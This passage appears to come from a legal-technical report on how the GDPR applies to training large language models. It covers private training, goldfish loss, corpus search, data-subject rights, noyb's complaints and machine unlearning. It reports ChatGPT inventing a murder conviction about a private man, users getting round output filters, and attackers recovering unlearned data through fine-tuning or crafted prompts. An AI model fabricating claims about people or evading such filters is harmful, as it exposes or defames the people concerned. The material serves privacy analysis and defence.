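McKenna and colleagues had derived scaling laws for private training, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data and computation. They trained models of up to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise. For a budget of 10²² operations, the best private model had about 100 million parameters, against about 10 billion without privacy. Beyond a certain point, extra computation hardly helped. With one sequence from each of 100 million people and ε = 1, that point came at a model of 114 million parameters.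 They suggest using data from a billion people at ε ≈ 10 to train a billion-parameter model optimally. Finding more people is harder for a developer than buying more chips. Protecting sequences instead of people, as Google did, gives many more protected units from the same web text, but a weaker guarantee for each person.

These drawbacks remain even with a very loose privacy budget. At ε = 1,000, the formal protection against membership inference is meaningless, yet the best training set-up was still closer to the one for ε = 1 than to the one for ordinary training. Such budgets may have some practical value, because earlier research found that they can stop attackers from reconstructing training data.

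These laws come from small models that fill in missing words, so extrapolating them to a frontier model is uncertain. With some changes to the method, they did predict VaultGemma's final loss to within 1%. Since VaultGemma, no developer is publicly known to have pretrained a larger language model with differential privacy.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

*Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that takes much less computation and changes only the training loss, which leaves out a fraction of the tokens, such as one in four. The omitted tokens still serve as context for later ones, but the model is never trained to predict them. If it later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess each omitted token, and a wrong guess usually makes the output diverge from the original.

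The gaps must fall in the same places each time a passage appears, or the model would eventually learn all of it. The program therefore skips a token or not based on a hash of the tokens just before it (13 in the suggested version), so the same preceding tokens always give the same result.

To provoke memorisation, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 Wikipedia articles, repeating each 100 times. It memorised 84 of them with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss. In a more realistic test, the team used the goldfish loss to train a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, which included 2,000 articles repeated 50 times each. The model reproduced those articles hardly better than a model that had not been trained on them, and benchmark scores barely changed. The main drawback is that the developer must process more text to get the same amount of learning,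 in this case 26.7 billion tokens instead of 20 billion (20 ÷ 0.75).

A later study, *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), prevented verbatim recall in models of up to 8 billion parameters, after up to 128 exposures, by skipping only 2% of tokens. The makers of Apertus, the Swiss open model, used the goldfish loss to pretrain a 70-billion-parameter model, so the method has worked at a far larger scale than differential privacy.

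But this method suits novels better than phone numbers. If each digit is one token and the program skips one token in four at random, the chance that it skips none of Anna's last four digits is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. If it skips one, the model has a one in ten chance of guessing it. Hans and colleagues also warn that slightly different copies of a passage may have gaps in different places. One membership inference attack still identified more than 60% of the training articles while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others.

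The goldfish loss, unlike differential privacy, comes with "no guarantees", as its creators acknowledge. It has an advantage with repeated text, because the bound from differential privacy loosens with every copy, while the goldfish loss skips the same tokens in each exact copy. A developer could also use it only on high-risk sources, which would mean losing even less of the training signal.

### Could Article 25 require differential privacy?

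The EDPB's Opinion on AI models gives particular weight to differential privacy and similar techniques, so a developer should at least consider them. Whether it must use differential privacy depends on Article 25's factors, which lead to different answers for different stages of training.

The case for requiring differential privacy is strongest where a developer fine-tunes a model on its users' data. People expect their messages to stay private, the developer can treat each account as the unit to protect, and the technique has been in commercial use for years. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported that Google had used differential privacy to train language models deployed in its phone keyboard, Gboard. Google has since published its training tools as free software. In a June 2026 conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha, McKenna and colleagues (2026) presented these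 tools as ready for private fine-tuning at production scale.

Google's newest keyboard system also lets outsiders check part of its privacy promise. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how phones encrypt their training data before uploading it. Only approved programs can obtain the keys, and the programs run in protected hardware that hides the data from Google. A public log lists the programs, so an auditor can read how they add noise. In a trial with 3.5 million devices in each group, a model trained this way matched the existing one on typing speed and corrections, with a privacy budget a third the size.

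That budget uses a different scale from ε. Under the standard conversion, with δ at 10⁻¹⁰, it corresponds to a fall in ε from about 8.3 to 4.7, so an authority should ask which scale a developer is using. The protected hardware also has known security weaknesses.

A frontier developer would reply that Google has used the new system only for keyboard word-prediction models of up to 10 million parameters. Evidence from larger models is mixed. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on new articles about AI, 37.7% of its claims were accurate without privacy protection, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The untuned model scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning at the stricter setting, ε = 8, taught it nothing measurable about the subject. However, private fine-tuning did not damage the model's existing knowledge.

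Whether differential privacy suits fine-tuning therefore depends on what the developer wants the model to learn. An assistant learns the tone and format of good answers from patterns that recur across thousands of users, the kind that differential privacy preserves best. The method is unsuitable if a company wants the model to know individual customers' details, but Article 25 gives the company good reason to keep those details in a database instead, where staff can correct them. For fine-tuning on user conversations, an authority could reasonably treat differential privacy as state of the art and expect a developer that rejects it to explain why. The protection would not cover anything the model had memorised in pretraining.

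The case against requiring DP-SGD is much stronger for frontier pretraining at present. The largest known model pretrained this way has 1 billion parameters and performs like a model from around 2020. On the scale drawn from the Kalkar decision, that looks closer to the frontier of research than to the best technology on the market. Besides this loss of performance, the guarantee covers individual sequences, so it may give little protection to someone who appears in several. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) adds that DP-SGD defends against an attacker who holds the weights, whereas a deployed model exposes only its outputs. This objection doesn't apply to a developer that publishes the weights.

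Requiring differential privacy would not be proportionate today, because it would set performance back five years. Supporters of a requirement can argue that the risk is unusually large, since a crawl covers most people who appear online, and that a method stays experimental as long as nobody has to use it. These are good reasons to fund research and to review the question regularly, as the design duty requires anyway. Rejecting differential privacy does not excuse a developer from using other effective measures. Skipping 2% of tokens is a small burden, and a developer that has not tried it, or something at least as good, would struggle to use cost as a defence.

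If a developer rejects differential privacy, an authority deciding a real case would need to see the developer's own measurements. The developer could train smaller models without differential privacy and with it at several values of ε, then compare how well they perform the final model's intended tasks and how often they disclose contact details. It could then use scaling laws to estimate roughly how much differential privacy would reduce the full model's performance. General statements that differential privacy harms performance would not be enough, because the harm varies so much with the task and the amount of data.

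A developer that claims to use differential privacy should supply:

- ε, δ and the protected unit, with an estimate of how many units one person may appear in
- the noise level, batch size, corpus size and number of steps, from which the authority can recalculate ε
- the training code and logs, because a mistake in clipping or sampling can invalidate the guarantee
- the stages that the guarantee leaves out, such as VaultGemma's tokenizer, which Google built without differential privacy

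The authority could also test the claim. Suppose the developer plants 10,000 invented phone numbers in the corpus before training, each in its own sequence and with four random final digits. A model that had learned none of them would complete about one correctly by chance. A guarantee of ε = 2 for each sequence would limit the expected number to about seven. If the model completed 500, the guarantee would almost certainly be false. A result of seven or fewer would be consistent with the guarantee but would not prove it, so the authority would still have to read the code.

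## Access, correction and objection when there is no record to look up

Filters and private training methods protect Anna without involving her, but the GDPR also gives her rights she can exercise herself. Article 15 lets her find out whether a controller processes her data and obtain a copy. She can have inaccurate data corrected under Article 16 and object to processing that relies on legitimate interest under Article 21. The controller normally has one month to answer.

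An insurer can look up a customer's file by number and show it, correct it or block its further use when the customer asks. Ruschemeier (2025) observes in *Generative AI and data protection* that data protection law assumes someone can identify each step of the processing and the data involved. She argues that the size of AI training sets makes this impossible by hand. Software can still do it for the corpus, but the weights contain no separate record for each person.

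### Searching trillions of tokens

In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained that OpenAI could not say what data ChatGPT stored about individual people or where the data came from (*ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it*, 2024). A developer can plausibly claim that it cannot answer these questions about a model's weights, but public search tools show that it may be able to answer them about the training corpus.

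*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine built on a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there, like entries in a dictionary. All the positions where "Anna Berg" starts are next to each other, so the engine only has to find the first and the last. It does this by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions (2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion).

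*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to answers from OLMo, an open model made by the Allen Institute for AI. It finds long passages in an answer that also appear word for word in the model's training data, and shows the documents that contain them. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compresses the index to 44% of the size of the text. Earlier systems needed indexes 2 to 29 times as large as the text.

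| Tool | Text it can search | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram | 5 trillion tokens | Under 20 milliseconds to count a phrase in one corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens |
| OLMoTrace | 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents | About 4.5 seconds to trace an answer of average length |
| Infini-gram mini | 46 terabytes | Up to 0.4 seconds to count a string of ten characters or fewer, and 2 seconds to retrieve a short extract |

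"Anna Berg" and "555 0142" are both short enough for the fastest searches in the last row. Building that index took the equivalent of 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors, or 19 hours on 75 such machines. Xu and colleagues estimate that 1,500 machines could index all of Common Crawl in the same 19 hours. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford this, so it would struggle to use cost under Article 25 to justify keeping an unsearchable corpus.

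### What an exact search misses

Many people may be called Anna Berg. *Infini-gram* allows searches that combine several terms, so the developer could look for pages that contain both her name and "multiple sclerosis". If 4,000 pages contain the name and six of them also contain the diagnosis, an employee can read all six. The employee must still check that each page is about the right woman, because sending Anna another patient's details would be a breach.

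These tools also find only exact matches. A search for "Anna Berg" misses "Ana Berg" unless someone adds that spelling as an alternative. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured a similar problem in code. After the researchers renamed the variables in copied code, OLMoTrace could match only the short pieces between the changed names. For passages longer than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did. A misspelt name would break up a match in the same way.

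A search for Anna's name will not find a page that calls her only "our treasurer". The developer could have a language model read pages likely to mention her, such as those of her cycling club, but Anna would first have to identify those pages. She can do that only if she already knows roughly where people have written about her.

The remaining obstacle is access to the corpus. Liu and colleagues say their tool can work for any model whose provider has the full training data, which the developer of a closed model normally does. Anna doesn't have that data, so she has to trust the developer's answer unless an authority repeats the search. Search tools also create a new risk by letting an employee collect everything the corpus contains about a person within seconds. A developer that builds such a tool should limit who can use it and log every search, as the default duty's rule on accessibility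 would suggest.

### When a developer says it cannot identify Anna

Under Article 11, a controller does not have to gather extra information about people it has no need to identify. If it can show that it cannot identify the person making a request, the rights in Articles 15 to 20, including access and correction, do not apply unless that person supplies information that makes identification possible.

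The right to object, in Article 21, is not on that list. But Article 12(2) forbids the controller to refuse a request under Articles 15 to 22 unless it demonstrates that it cannot identify the person, so the burden of proof is on the developer. Under Recital 57, a controller should also not refuse information that a person offers in support of a request.

This exemption is narrow for the corpus. A developer may not know that Anna exists until she writes to it, but once she sends her name and the address of the forum page, an engineer can find her line. It is harder to check that the person writing is Anna and not someone else, such as a suspicious employer. The developer could send a code to the phone number in the entry. If the number is out of date, it may have to ask for other proof, which it should delete once it has answered her.

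A developer can more credibly say that it cannot find Anna's data in the weights. But it can test the model with her details, so it should not rely on Article 11 before trying that.

### Access to weights and outputs

If the weights count as personal data, which is disputed, Article 15 would entitle Anna to a copy of her data in them, but nobody could make a copy she could read. Feretzakis, Vagena and colleagues (2025), in *GDPR and Large Language Models*, suggest using auditing tools to detect personal data in a model, answering access requests by querying the model, and publishing reports on data sources. Anna would learn least from the reports, because they describe the corpus as a whole.

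A useful answer based on queries would tell Anna which prompts and settings the developer tried and how often the model completed her number compared with random guessing. It could also include the model's answers to an ordinary question, such as "Who is Anna Berg?"

If the developer stores users' conversations, it can search them for Anna's name and tell her what its assistant has said about her, but not what it might say in answer to future questions. Under Article 15(4), the copy she receives must not harm the rights of others, so the developer would have to remove anything that showed who had asked.

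### When privacy measures defeat individual rights

A developer's attempt to protect people can make it impossible for them to access their data. Veale, Binns and Ausloos (2018), in *When data protection by design and data subject rights clash*, argue that removing identifiers often leaves data that the controller can no longer search by person but that a capable attacker can still link to people. Unlike the controller, the attacker can use stolen databases and tolerate many mistakes. A mistake by the controller could give one person's data to another. The person therefore still bears the risk of a leak but can no longer have the data shown to them or deleted.

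Transport for London, for example, recorded more than 500 million connection requests from phones at 54 stations in late 2016. It scrambled each phone's identifier using a salt, a secret string that makes the scrambling hard to reverse, and destroyed the salt when the trial ended. It refused access requests, saying the data were now anonymous. But it also refused to release the dataset under freedom of information law, arguing that it was personal data because someone could identify people by matching it with other data.

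The other example is Apple, which stored Siri recordings under a random identifier for each device. When one of the researchers asked for his recordings, Apple replied that it had "not built any tool" to retrieve them. Veale and colleagues argue that retrieval is a standard function of databases, and that choosing not to provide it does not justify refusing someone's rights. A developer that leaves its corpus unindexed and then says it can't find Anna's data is in much the same position as Apple.

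Two measures that look like good design could cause this conflict in AI training. If the developer pseudonymises Anna's entry, a search for her name fails, although a stranger may still be able to trace the entry to the forum. If the developer deletes the raw crawl after training, it complies with storage limitation but destroys the only readable evidence of which of her data it took, and the trained model may still produce her phone number.

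The Court of Justice dealt with a similar conflict in *Rijkeboer* (2009). The city of Rotterdam had kept a resident's basic data but deleted, after one year, its records of who had received them. The Court held that the right of access must extend to the past, and that one year was too short unless longer storage would be an excessive burden. Under Recital 64 of the GDPR, however, a controller should not keep personal data solely to answer possible requests.

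Veale and colleagues suggest that a controller could build a separate lookup system for answering requests, accept identifying details that people volunteer, record in its impact assessment how its privacy measures disadvantage people, and tell people in advance which rights they will be unable to use. They concede that a central lookup list would be valuable to an attacker. For a web corpus, the developer could reduce this danger by deleting the text but keeping the page addresses, the dates of collection and a hash of each document. Anna could then learn that her page was in the corpus, and the list would not contain her diagnosis.

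### Correcting a memorised error

Suppose Anna's doctors conclude that she has a different illness and she asks the developer to correct her entry. An engineer can change or delete the line in the corpus. The developer might reply that the corpus is accurate because it records what was posted on the forum, and under Article 5 accuracy does depend on the purpose of the processing. That defence is weak if the developer uses the text to train an assistant that answers questions about people. Even if the developer makes the correction, it will affect only models trained afterwards.

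Ruschemeier compares this with search engines, which can correct or remove a reference to a source. A language model generates new text for every question, and in her view an incorrect answer cannot be corrected for the future. This slightly overstates the problem, since fine-tuning can make the right answer more likely and an output filter can block the wrong one, though neither is certain to work for every wording of the question. Fine-tuning the model to give Anna's true diagnosis would also mean training it on more of her health data, and she might prefer an assistant that says nothing about her health.

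### Correcting an invented statement

noyb's two complaints against OpenAI concern false statements in ChatGPT's answers. It filed the first in Austria in April 2024 for an unnamed public figure, who confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was Max Schrems, noyb's founder. ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for him. According to the complaint, OpenAI told him that it could not stop this, and did not disclose which data had led to the error. noyb also quotes OpenAI as saying that factual accuracy in language models "remains an area of active research".

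noyb filed the second complaint with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025 (noyb, 2025). A man with no public role had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. He has never faced a criminal charge, but the answer correctly gave his home town and number of sons. OpenAI sent him a standard reply. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the statement and fine-tune the model, and suggested a fine. noyb acknowledges that ChatGPT now searches the web, which may make the same answer less likely.

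If a model repeats Anna's old diagnosis because it has memorised the forum entry, the developer can find the entry and remove it before the next training run. But deleting a page from the corpus would probably not have prevented the false claim that the Norwegian man killed his children. A model can produce such a claim by combining a name with the usual pattern of crime reports, so there may be no source to correct. Removing the true pages about him could even make false claims more likely, because the model would have fewer facts about him to draw on.

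A corpus search can help tell these cases apart. If a document contains the false statement beside the person's name, the developer should treat it as the likely source, though Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not prove the document caused the answer. If the search finds the name and the home town but no crime, invention is the better explanation, and the developer has to change how the model behaves when it lacks reliable information.

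An invented statement about a person can still fall under the GDPR. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), argues that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The answer about the Norwegian man plainly appeared factual, since it included dates, ages and a prison sentence. But a false output does not automatically breach the accuracy principle, which requires "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data. noyb treats OpenAI's general warning that outputs may be wrong as an admission that the company cannot comply. The warning is better seen as one such step, though a weak one, because readers can't tell from it which statements to distrust.

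Article 25 could require a stronger step that an authority can measure. The developer could ask its assistant about 1,000 private individuals who had agreed to take part, and count how often it made up a biography instead of replying that it had no information. A fall from 300 invented biographies to ten would be good evidence that the measure was effective, even though nobody had corrected a record.

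Neither complaint has produced a known decision. According to noyb's log of the Austrian case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, OpenAI answered Schrems's access request in June 2024, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. The case went to Ireland's DPC, which passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending that December. In the Norwegian case, noyb had argued that Norway could decide the complaint itself because OpenAI's Irish office had no real power over the model. The DPC took over as lead authority anyway, and noyb listed the case as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing it.

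### Objecting before and after training

To object under Article 21, Anna must give grounds relating to her particular situation. The developer must then stop processing her data unless it shows compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests. She has a strong case because the entry reveals an illness and, if she published it herself, she did so for other patients. A minister who wanted every mention of a scandal removed would have a much weaker case.

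Developers take objections through online forms. An objection linked to a social media account is easy to apply because software can exclude everything the account has posted. For the open web, people have to provide page addresses or details that the developer can search for. Other forms mainly address a model's answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form* describes a form meant to limit the damage from false statements about people, and expresses doubt that it will solve the underlying problem.

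The effect of an objection depends mostly on when it arrives.

| When Anna objects | Corpus | Weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crawl | The crawler skips the page | The model never trains on it | A live web search may still find the page |
| After the crawl, before training | An engineer finds and deletes her line | The model never trains on it | As above |
| Halfway through a single pass over the corpus | An engineer deletes her line | There is a 50% chance that the model has already trained on it | The developer can add a filter |
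| After release as a hosted service | Deletion helps only the next model | Nothing changes without further training | The developer can add a filter |
| After publication of the weights | Deletion helps only the next model | Downloaded copies stay the same | Each company running a copy needs its own filter |

Even an objection that arrives before training starts may not keep the data out. Suppose the developer fixes its corpus on 1 April and starts training on 15 April. If Anna objects on 20 March, the one-month limit lets the developer answer as late as 20 April, by which time the program may already have used her line. Under Article 18, she can require the developer to restrict its use of her data while it considers her objection. A well-designed form would automatically hold back the pages she lists as soon as she submits it.

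Design can secure Anna's right to object before collection better than it can secure her other rights. The developer only needs to add her page to the crawler's list of excluded addresses, without having to find her in the weights or settle whether they contain personal data. An authority can check that the list works by submitting a test page of its own for exclusion and later searching the corpus for it.

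The list also has to cover copies. Veale and colleagues describe a shared register that let people opt out of Wi-Fi tracking in shops. The register identified phones by their hardware addresses, so when newer iPhones began changing those addresses for privacy reasons, their owners' opt-outs stopped working. A list of web addresses would fail similarly if another site copied Anna's forum.

The developer could therefore also store her phone number and remove any text that contains it. It could store a hash to avoid keeping the number in readable form, but there are only ten million seven-digit numbers, and a computer could find the right one by hashing them all in seconds. The developer would have to mix in a secret key, as Transport for London did with its salt, and keep the key safe instead of destroying it, so it can check later crawls.

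None of this helps if Anna learns about the model only when it is released. A developer that wanted the right to object to be effective would publish a list of the sites it planned to crawl and a deadline for objections before it collected anything. Even then, few patients would read the list, so the forum's operator would probably have to tell its members.

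## Erasing a person's data from a trained model

If Anna objects after a model's release, it is too late to keep her line out of the weights, so she has to ask the developer to remove it. Article 17 of the GDPR gives her a right to erasure, also known as the right to be forgotten. An engineer can delete her line from the corpus in minutes. Remedies for the weights range from training a new model without her data to hiding the data behind a filter, and the cheaper remedies are weaker.

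### What Article 17 requires

A controller must erase a person's data "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies. Anna's best ground is probably that the developer processed her data unlawfully. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) gives the example of someone who shows a developer that its training data include sensitive information about them and that no exception covers it. Anna could also rely on a successful objection under Article 21. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for freedom of expression, research and legal claims. An authority can order erasure even if nobody has asked for it.

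The duty also extends to copies. Under Article 19, the controller must tell everyone it disclosed the data to about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If it made the data public, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers. This is difficult because companies often adapt one another's models. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen et al., 2026) uses its title phrase for versions that other companies derive from a model with too little transparency for anyone to trace them. Each version may inherit Anna's phone number. For shared datasets, the CNIL recommends licences that oblige reusers to pass on erasures. A developer could put the same term in the licence for its weights, but would struggle to enforce it against people who download them anonymously.

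The CNIL's view is that the right to erasure under Article 17 covers any model that is not anonymous. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that it is still unsettled how Article 17 applies to models. The paper considers it extreme to delete a whole model at one person's request, since the model also learned from many other people's data.

### Retraining without the data

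The surest way to remove Anna's line is to delete it from the corpus and retrain the model from scratch. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) uses this as the standard for successful unlearning. Because training is partly random, the paper compares probabilities: training on a person's data and then unlearning it must be as likely to produce any given model as training without that data.

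Retraining meets this definition, but Shrishak (2025) points out in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, a report for the EDPB, that the developer needs to have kept the corpus. A developer that deleted its corpus early to comply with storage limitation would lose its strongest means of erasure.

Retraining also does less for Anna than she might expect. Bogen and colleagues explain that a model may still produce a phone number after the developer has removed every text containing it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like. This would rarely happen with a random number, but it is more likely with a diagnosis. If a user describes Anna's symptoms and medication, a model that has never seen her name may correctly infer that she has multiple sclerosis.

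Lawyers disagree about whether Anna can demand retraining. Grasshoff and colleagues compare two positions. Juliussen and colleagues argue that Article 17 supports such a request because only full retraining is proven to guarantee erasure. The CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person against the cost to the developer. In its example, a public figure asks a developer to erase them from a model that correctly describes their official functions. Because retraining is so expensive, the request "may in principle be rejected". Anna has a stronger case because she is a private person and the data concern her health, but a new frontier training run for one phone number would still be hard to justify.

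A developer can spread the cost by collecting requests and retraining periodically. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), an earlier consultation draft, suggests this and notes that the developer can extend the usual one-month deadline by two months for complex requests. A developer that trains a new model every six months would still miss the deadline for many people.

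### Retraining only part of the model

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a training method that makes exact removal cheaper. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. The developer divides the corpus into separate parts, called shards, and each shard into smaller slices.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, adding one slice at a time and saving a copy of the weights before each new slice.
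3. To answer a question, it runs all the models and combines their results, for example by majority vote.
4. When someone asks for erasure, it deletes their data and retrains only the model for that shard, starting from the last copy saved before the slice in question.

With 20 shards of equal size, and ignoring the savings from slices, one request costs 1/20, or 5%, of a full retraining. The advantage shrinks as requests accumulate. If k requests fall on the shards at random, the expected share of shards that the developer must retrain is

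share affected = 1 − (1 − 1/20)ᵏ

| Requests | Shards affected | Cost if handled together | Cost if handled one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% of a full retraining | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| 60 | 95% | 95% | 300% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 500% |

This matches Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than about three requests per shard. One person's request can also reduce the savings as much as several requests would. If five pages in different parts of the corpus mention Anna, removing her data would affect about 23% of the shards on average.

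More shards would help, but each model would then learn from less data. With 20 shards and 50 slices, the team removed data from a model trained on shopping records 4.63 times as fast as by full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by more than 19 points. Starting every shard's model from one already trained on other data reduced the loss to about two points. This would not help Anna, because her line is in the pretraining data a frontier developer would use to build the starting model.

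Frontier developers therefore have good reasons not to train this way. They would have to replace one model trained on the whole corpus with 20 models, each trained on a twentieth of it, and run all 20 to generate every token. With 50 slices per model, they would also have to store 1,000 sets of weights. Bogen and colleagues add that developers have to choose such a method before training, because they cannot convert an existing model to it. Research on SISA continues, but mostly on smaller problems. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), for example, uses it to remove whole categories from image classifiers.

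Parts of the idea could still be useful. Bourtoule and colleagues show that a developer can reduce retraining by grouping the data that people are most likely to want erased. A frontier developer could train on these sources last and save a copy of the weights before starting on them. If it then had to remove one of them, such as a patient forum, it would repeat only the final stage. Fine-tuning is even easier to divide, because a company that trains a separate adapter on each client's data can delete one without changing the others.

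### How approximate unlearning works

Approximate unlearning starts with the finished model and adjusts its weights so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. This takes far less computation than retraining. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the sign in the ordinary training formula:

new weight = old weight + η × (rate of change of the loss with respect to that weight)

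Each step makes Anna's line less probable. If the developer takes too many steps, the model gets worse at other tasks, because the same weights also help it write about other people and other illnesses. Most newer methods try to limit this damage. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on text that the model should keep. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) compares the model with a copy of the original and makes smaller changes as the unwanted text becomes less likely. Another method trains the model to reply that it does not know. Representation misdirection (RMU) changes the model's internal activity so that it becomes close to noise when the model is asked about the unwanted subject.

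Researchers need a known correct result to test these methods. TOFU, a common benchmark, provides one by using 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about all 200, apply an unlearning method to remove a few, and compare the result with a model that was never trained on those few. MUSE uses news articles and Harry Potter books to test whether a model can still recite the removed text, answer questions about it or reveal that it was in the training data. It also measures what else the model has lost and whether the method still works for large or repeated removals. WMDP tests the removal of a whole field of knowledge, using multiple-choice questions on dangerous subjects such as biological weapons.

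Scores on these tests have improved quickly. *BLADE* (2026) compares eight methods for making a model with 3 billion parameters forget two authors, who make up 1% of the TOFU data. An AI judge rated how well each model had forgotten them and how well it still answered other questions. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, gradient ascent scored 0.59, NPO 0.64 and the study's own method 0.97.

A score of 0.97 is impressive, but it is for two invented authors whom the model had recently learned about from a known set of questions. To unlearn Anna's data, the developer would first have to find every passage about her in a corpus of trillions of tokens. The test also measures only the model's answers to questions.

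### When removed knowledge returns

Many erasure methods stop a model from expressing knowledge that its weights still hold. The clearest sign of this is that the knowledge returns quickly with a little more training. *BLADE* fine-tuned models once on the data they had supposedly forgotten, and both its own method and its closest competitor performed worse afterward.

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports unlearning results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Gradient ascent cut the model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 64.8% to 38.9%. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 100 questions from the same subject. Its score rose to 61.0% after 25 training steps, reversing about 85% of the drop, and to 64.5% after 100 steps. With a more resistant unlearning method, the score after 100 steps was 58.4%.

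*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) tested edits that made a model stop producing a planted secret. When the researchers trained the edited models on the secret itself, it returned within one to three steps, compared with two for the unedited model. A tool that reads the model's internal activity could detect the secret throughout. Training on unrelated text did not bring the secret back.

Other research is less reassuring on that last point. The survey *SoK* (2025) cites studies in which supposedly erased knowledge returned after fine-tuning on other data. In another study it cites, attackers without access to the weights recovered 54% of such knowledge by adding specially chosen strings to their prompts. The results probably differ because the studies tested different methods and kinds of knowledge. An authority could not assume from one favourable test that a developer's method was safe.

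Further training is less of a threat to Anna if the attacker has to train the model on her phone number to recover it, because the attacker must already know the number. The risk is greater when the developer has removed many people's data at once. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) warns that retraining on some of the removed items can restore others that the attacker does not have. If the developer made the model unlearn all 1,000 entries on Anna's forum, someone who had saved 100 of them might fine-tune the model on those and get it to produce hers as well. This is possible with published weights and with any hosted model that customers can fine-tune.

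Compression can also undo unlearning. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.412 to 0.407 and compression then rounds it to the nearest tenth, the weight becomes 0.4, just as it would have without unlearning. This is most likely to happen with methods that make very small changes to protect the model's other abilities.

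Researchers have begun to explain why unlearned knowledge can return. *Erase or Hide?* reports that unlearning can create neurons that suppress the knowledge while leaving it in place. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that most methods change the strongest patterns in a model's internal activity, which later training easily restores, and that changing the weaker patterns gives more lasting results. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a method that resists relearning better than gradient ascent or NPO, but not as well as retraining. Unlearning is improving, but none of these methods guarantees that the data are gone.

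There is also no accepted way to check that unlearning has worked. Developers often run a membership inference attack on the removed data and consider the removal successful if the attack does little better than guessing. Shrishak objects that a well-made model may resist the attack anyway, so it could pass the test even if the developer had removed nothing. Unlearning can also expose the data it removes. Grasshoff and colleagues cite research in which attackers reconstructed deleted data by comparing a model before and after unlearning. If a developer published a corrected version of its weights while the old one was still in circulation, anyone could make this comparison.

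Bogen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is unlikely ever to deliver full legal compliance by itself. They distinguish removing the influence of particular training data from suppressing particular outputs, two aims that the term "unlearning" tends to merge. Suppressing outputs does not satisfy a law that requires removing the data's influence. Where a law concerns outputs, they expect regulators to ask whether the developer made a reasonable effort, and to judge this by how hard it is to extract the information afterwards. That standard suits Article 25, which already requires measures to be effective, better than it suits Article 17, which requires a controller to erase the data.

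### Filtering the outputs

An output filter leaves the weights unchanged and checks each answer before the user sees it, blocking or changing any answer that contains a listed item or breaks a rule. The developer can add Anna's phone number to the list within hours, well inside the one-month deadline. Feretzakis and colleagues observe that many deployed systems rely on such partial solutions.

Filtering outputs against a list of names works badly. The developer has to keep Anna's details in order to block them, which creates another store of personal data that someone could steal. A filter on "Anna Berg" would also block information about every other woman of that name, and a curious employer might infer from a sudden refusal to discuss her that she had asked for erasure. The CNIL prefers general rules against producing personal data to lists of people who have complained, according to PPC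 Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. A rule against giving out private phone numbers would protect Anna before she complained, as well as people who never complain. But it would have to distinguish her number from a clinic's, and it would not stop the assistant from revealing her diagnosis. Users can also get round filters, for instance by asking for the number spelled out in words.

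The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping treat filters mainly as an immediate response. If special category data appear in a model's answers, the developer must act at once, for example by updating the filter or restricting certain prompts, and should consider unlearning in the longer term. The EDPB accepts that unlearning might replace filters and retraining if it could one day guarantee deletion, but the relearning results show that it cannot yet do so.

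### Whether a filter is a remedy

Privacy World argues that a filter mitigates the harm without remedying it. Anna's data stay in the weights, and the filter only keeps them out of the model's output. The commentary adds that if such measures can change the outcome of the balancing test for legitimate interest, authorities end up rewarding the developer's effort instead of measuring the effect on people.

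The commentary makes the same objection to the EDPB's use of *GC and Others*, the ruling on search engines. The Court could be flexible with search engines because they can undo the harm to one person. If Anna asks Google to remove a result for her name, Google can do so, and she can check by searching again. The commentary argues that models offer nothing comparable, so the EDPB has extended the Court's flexibility to them without the Court's reason for it.

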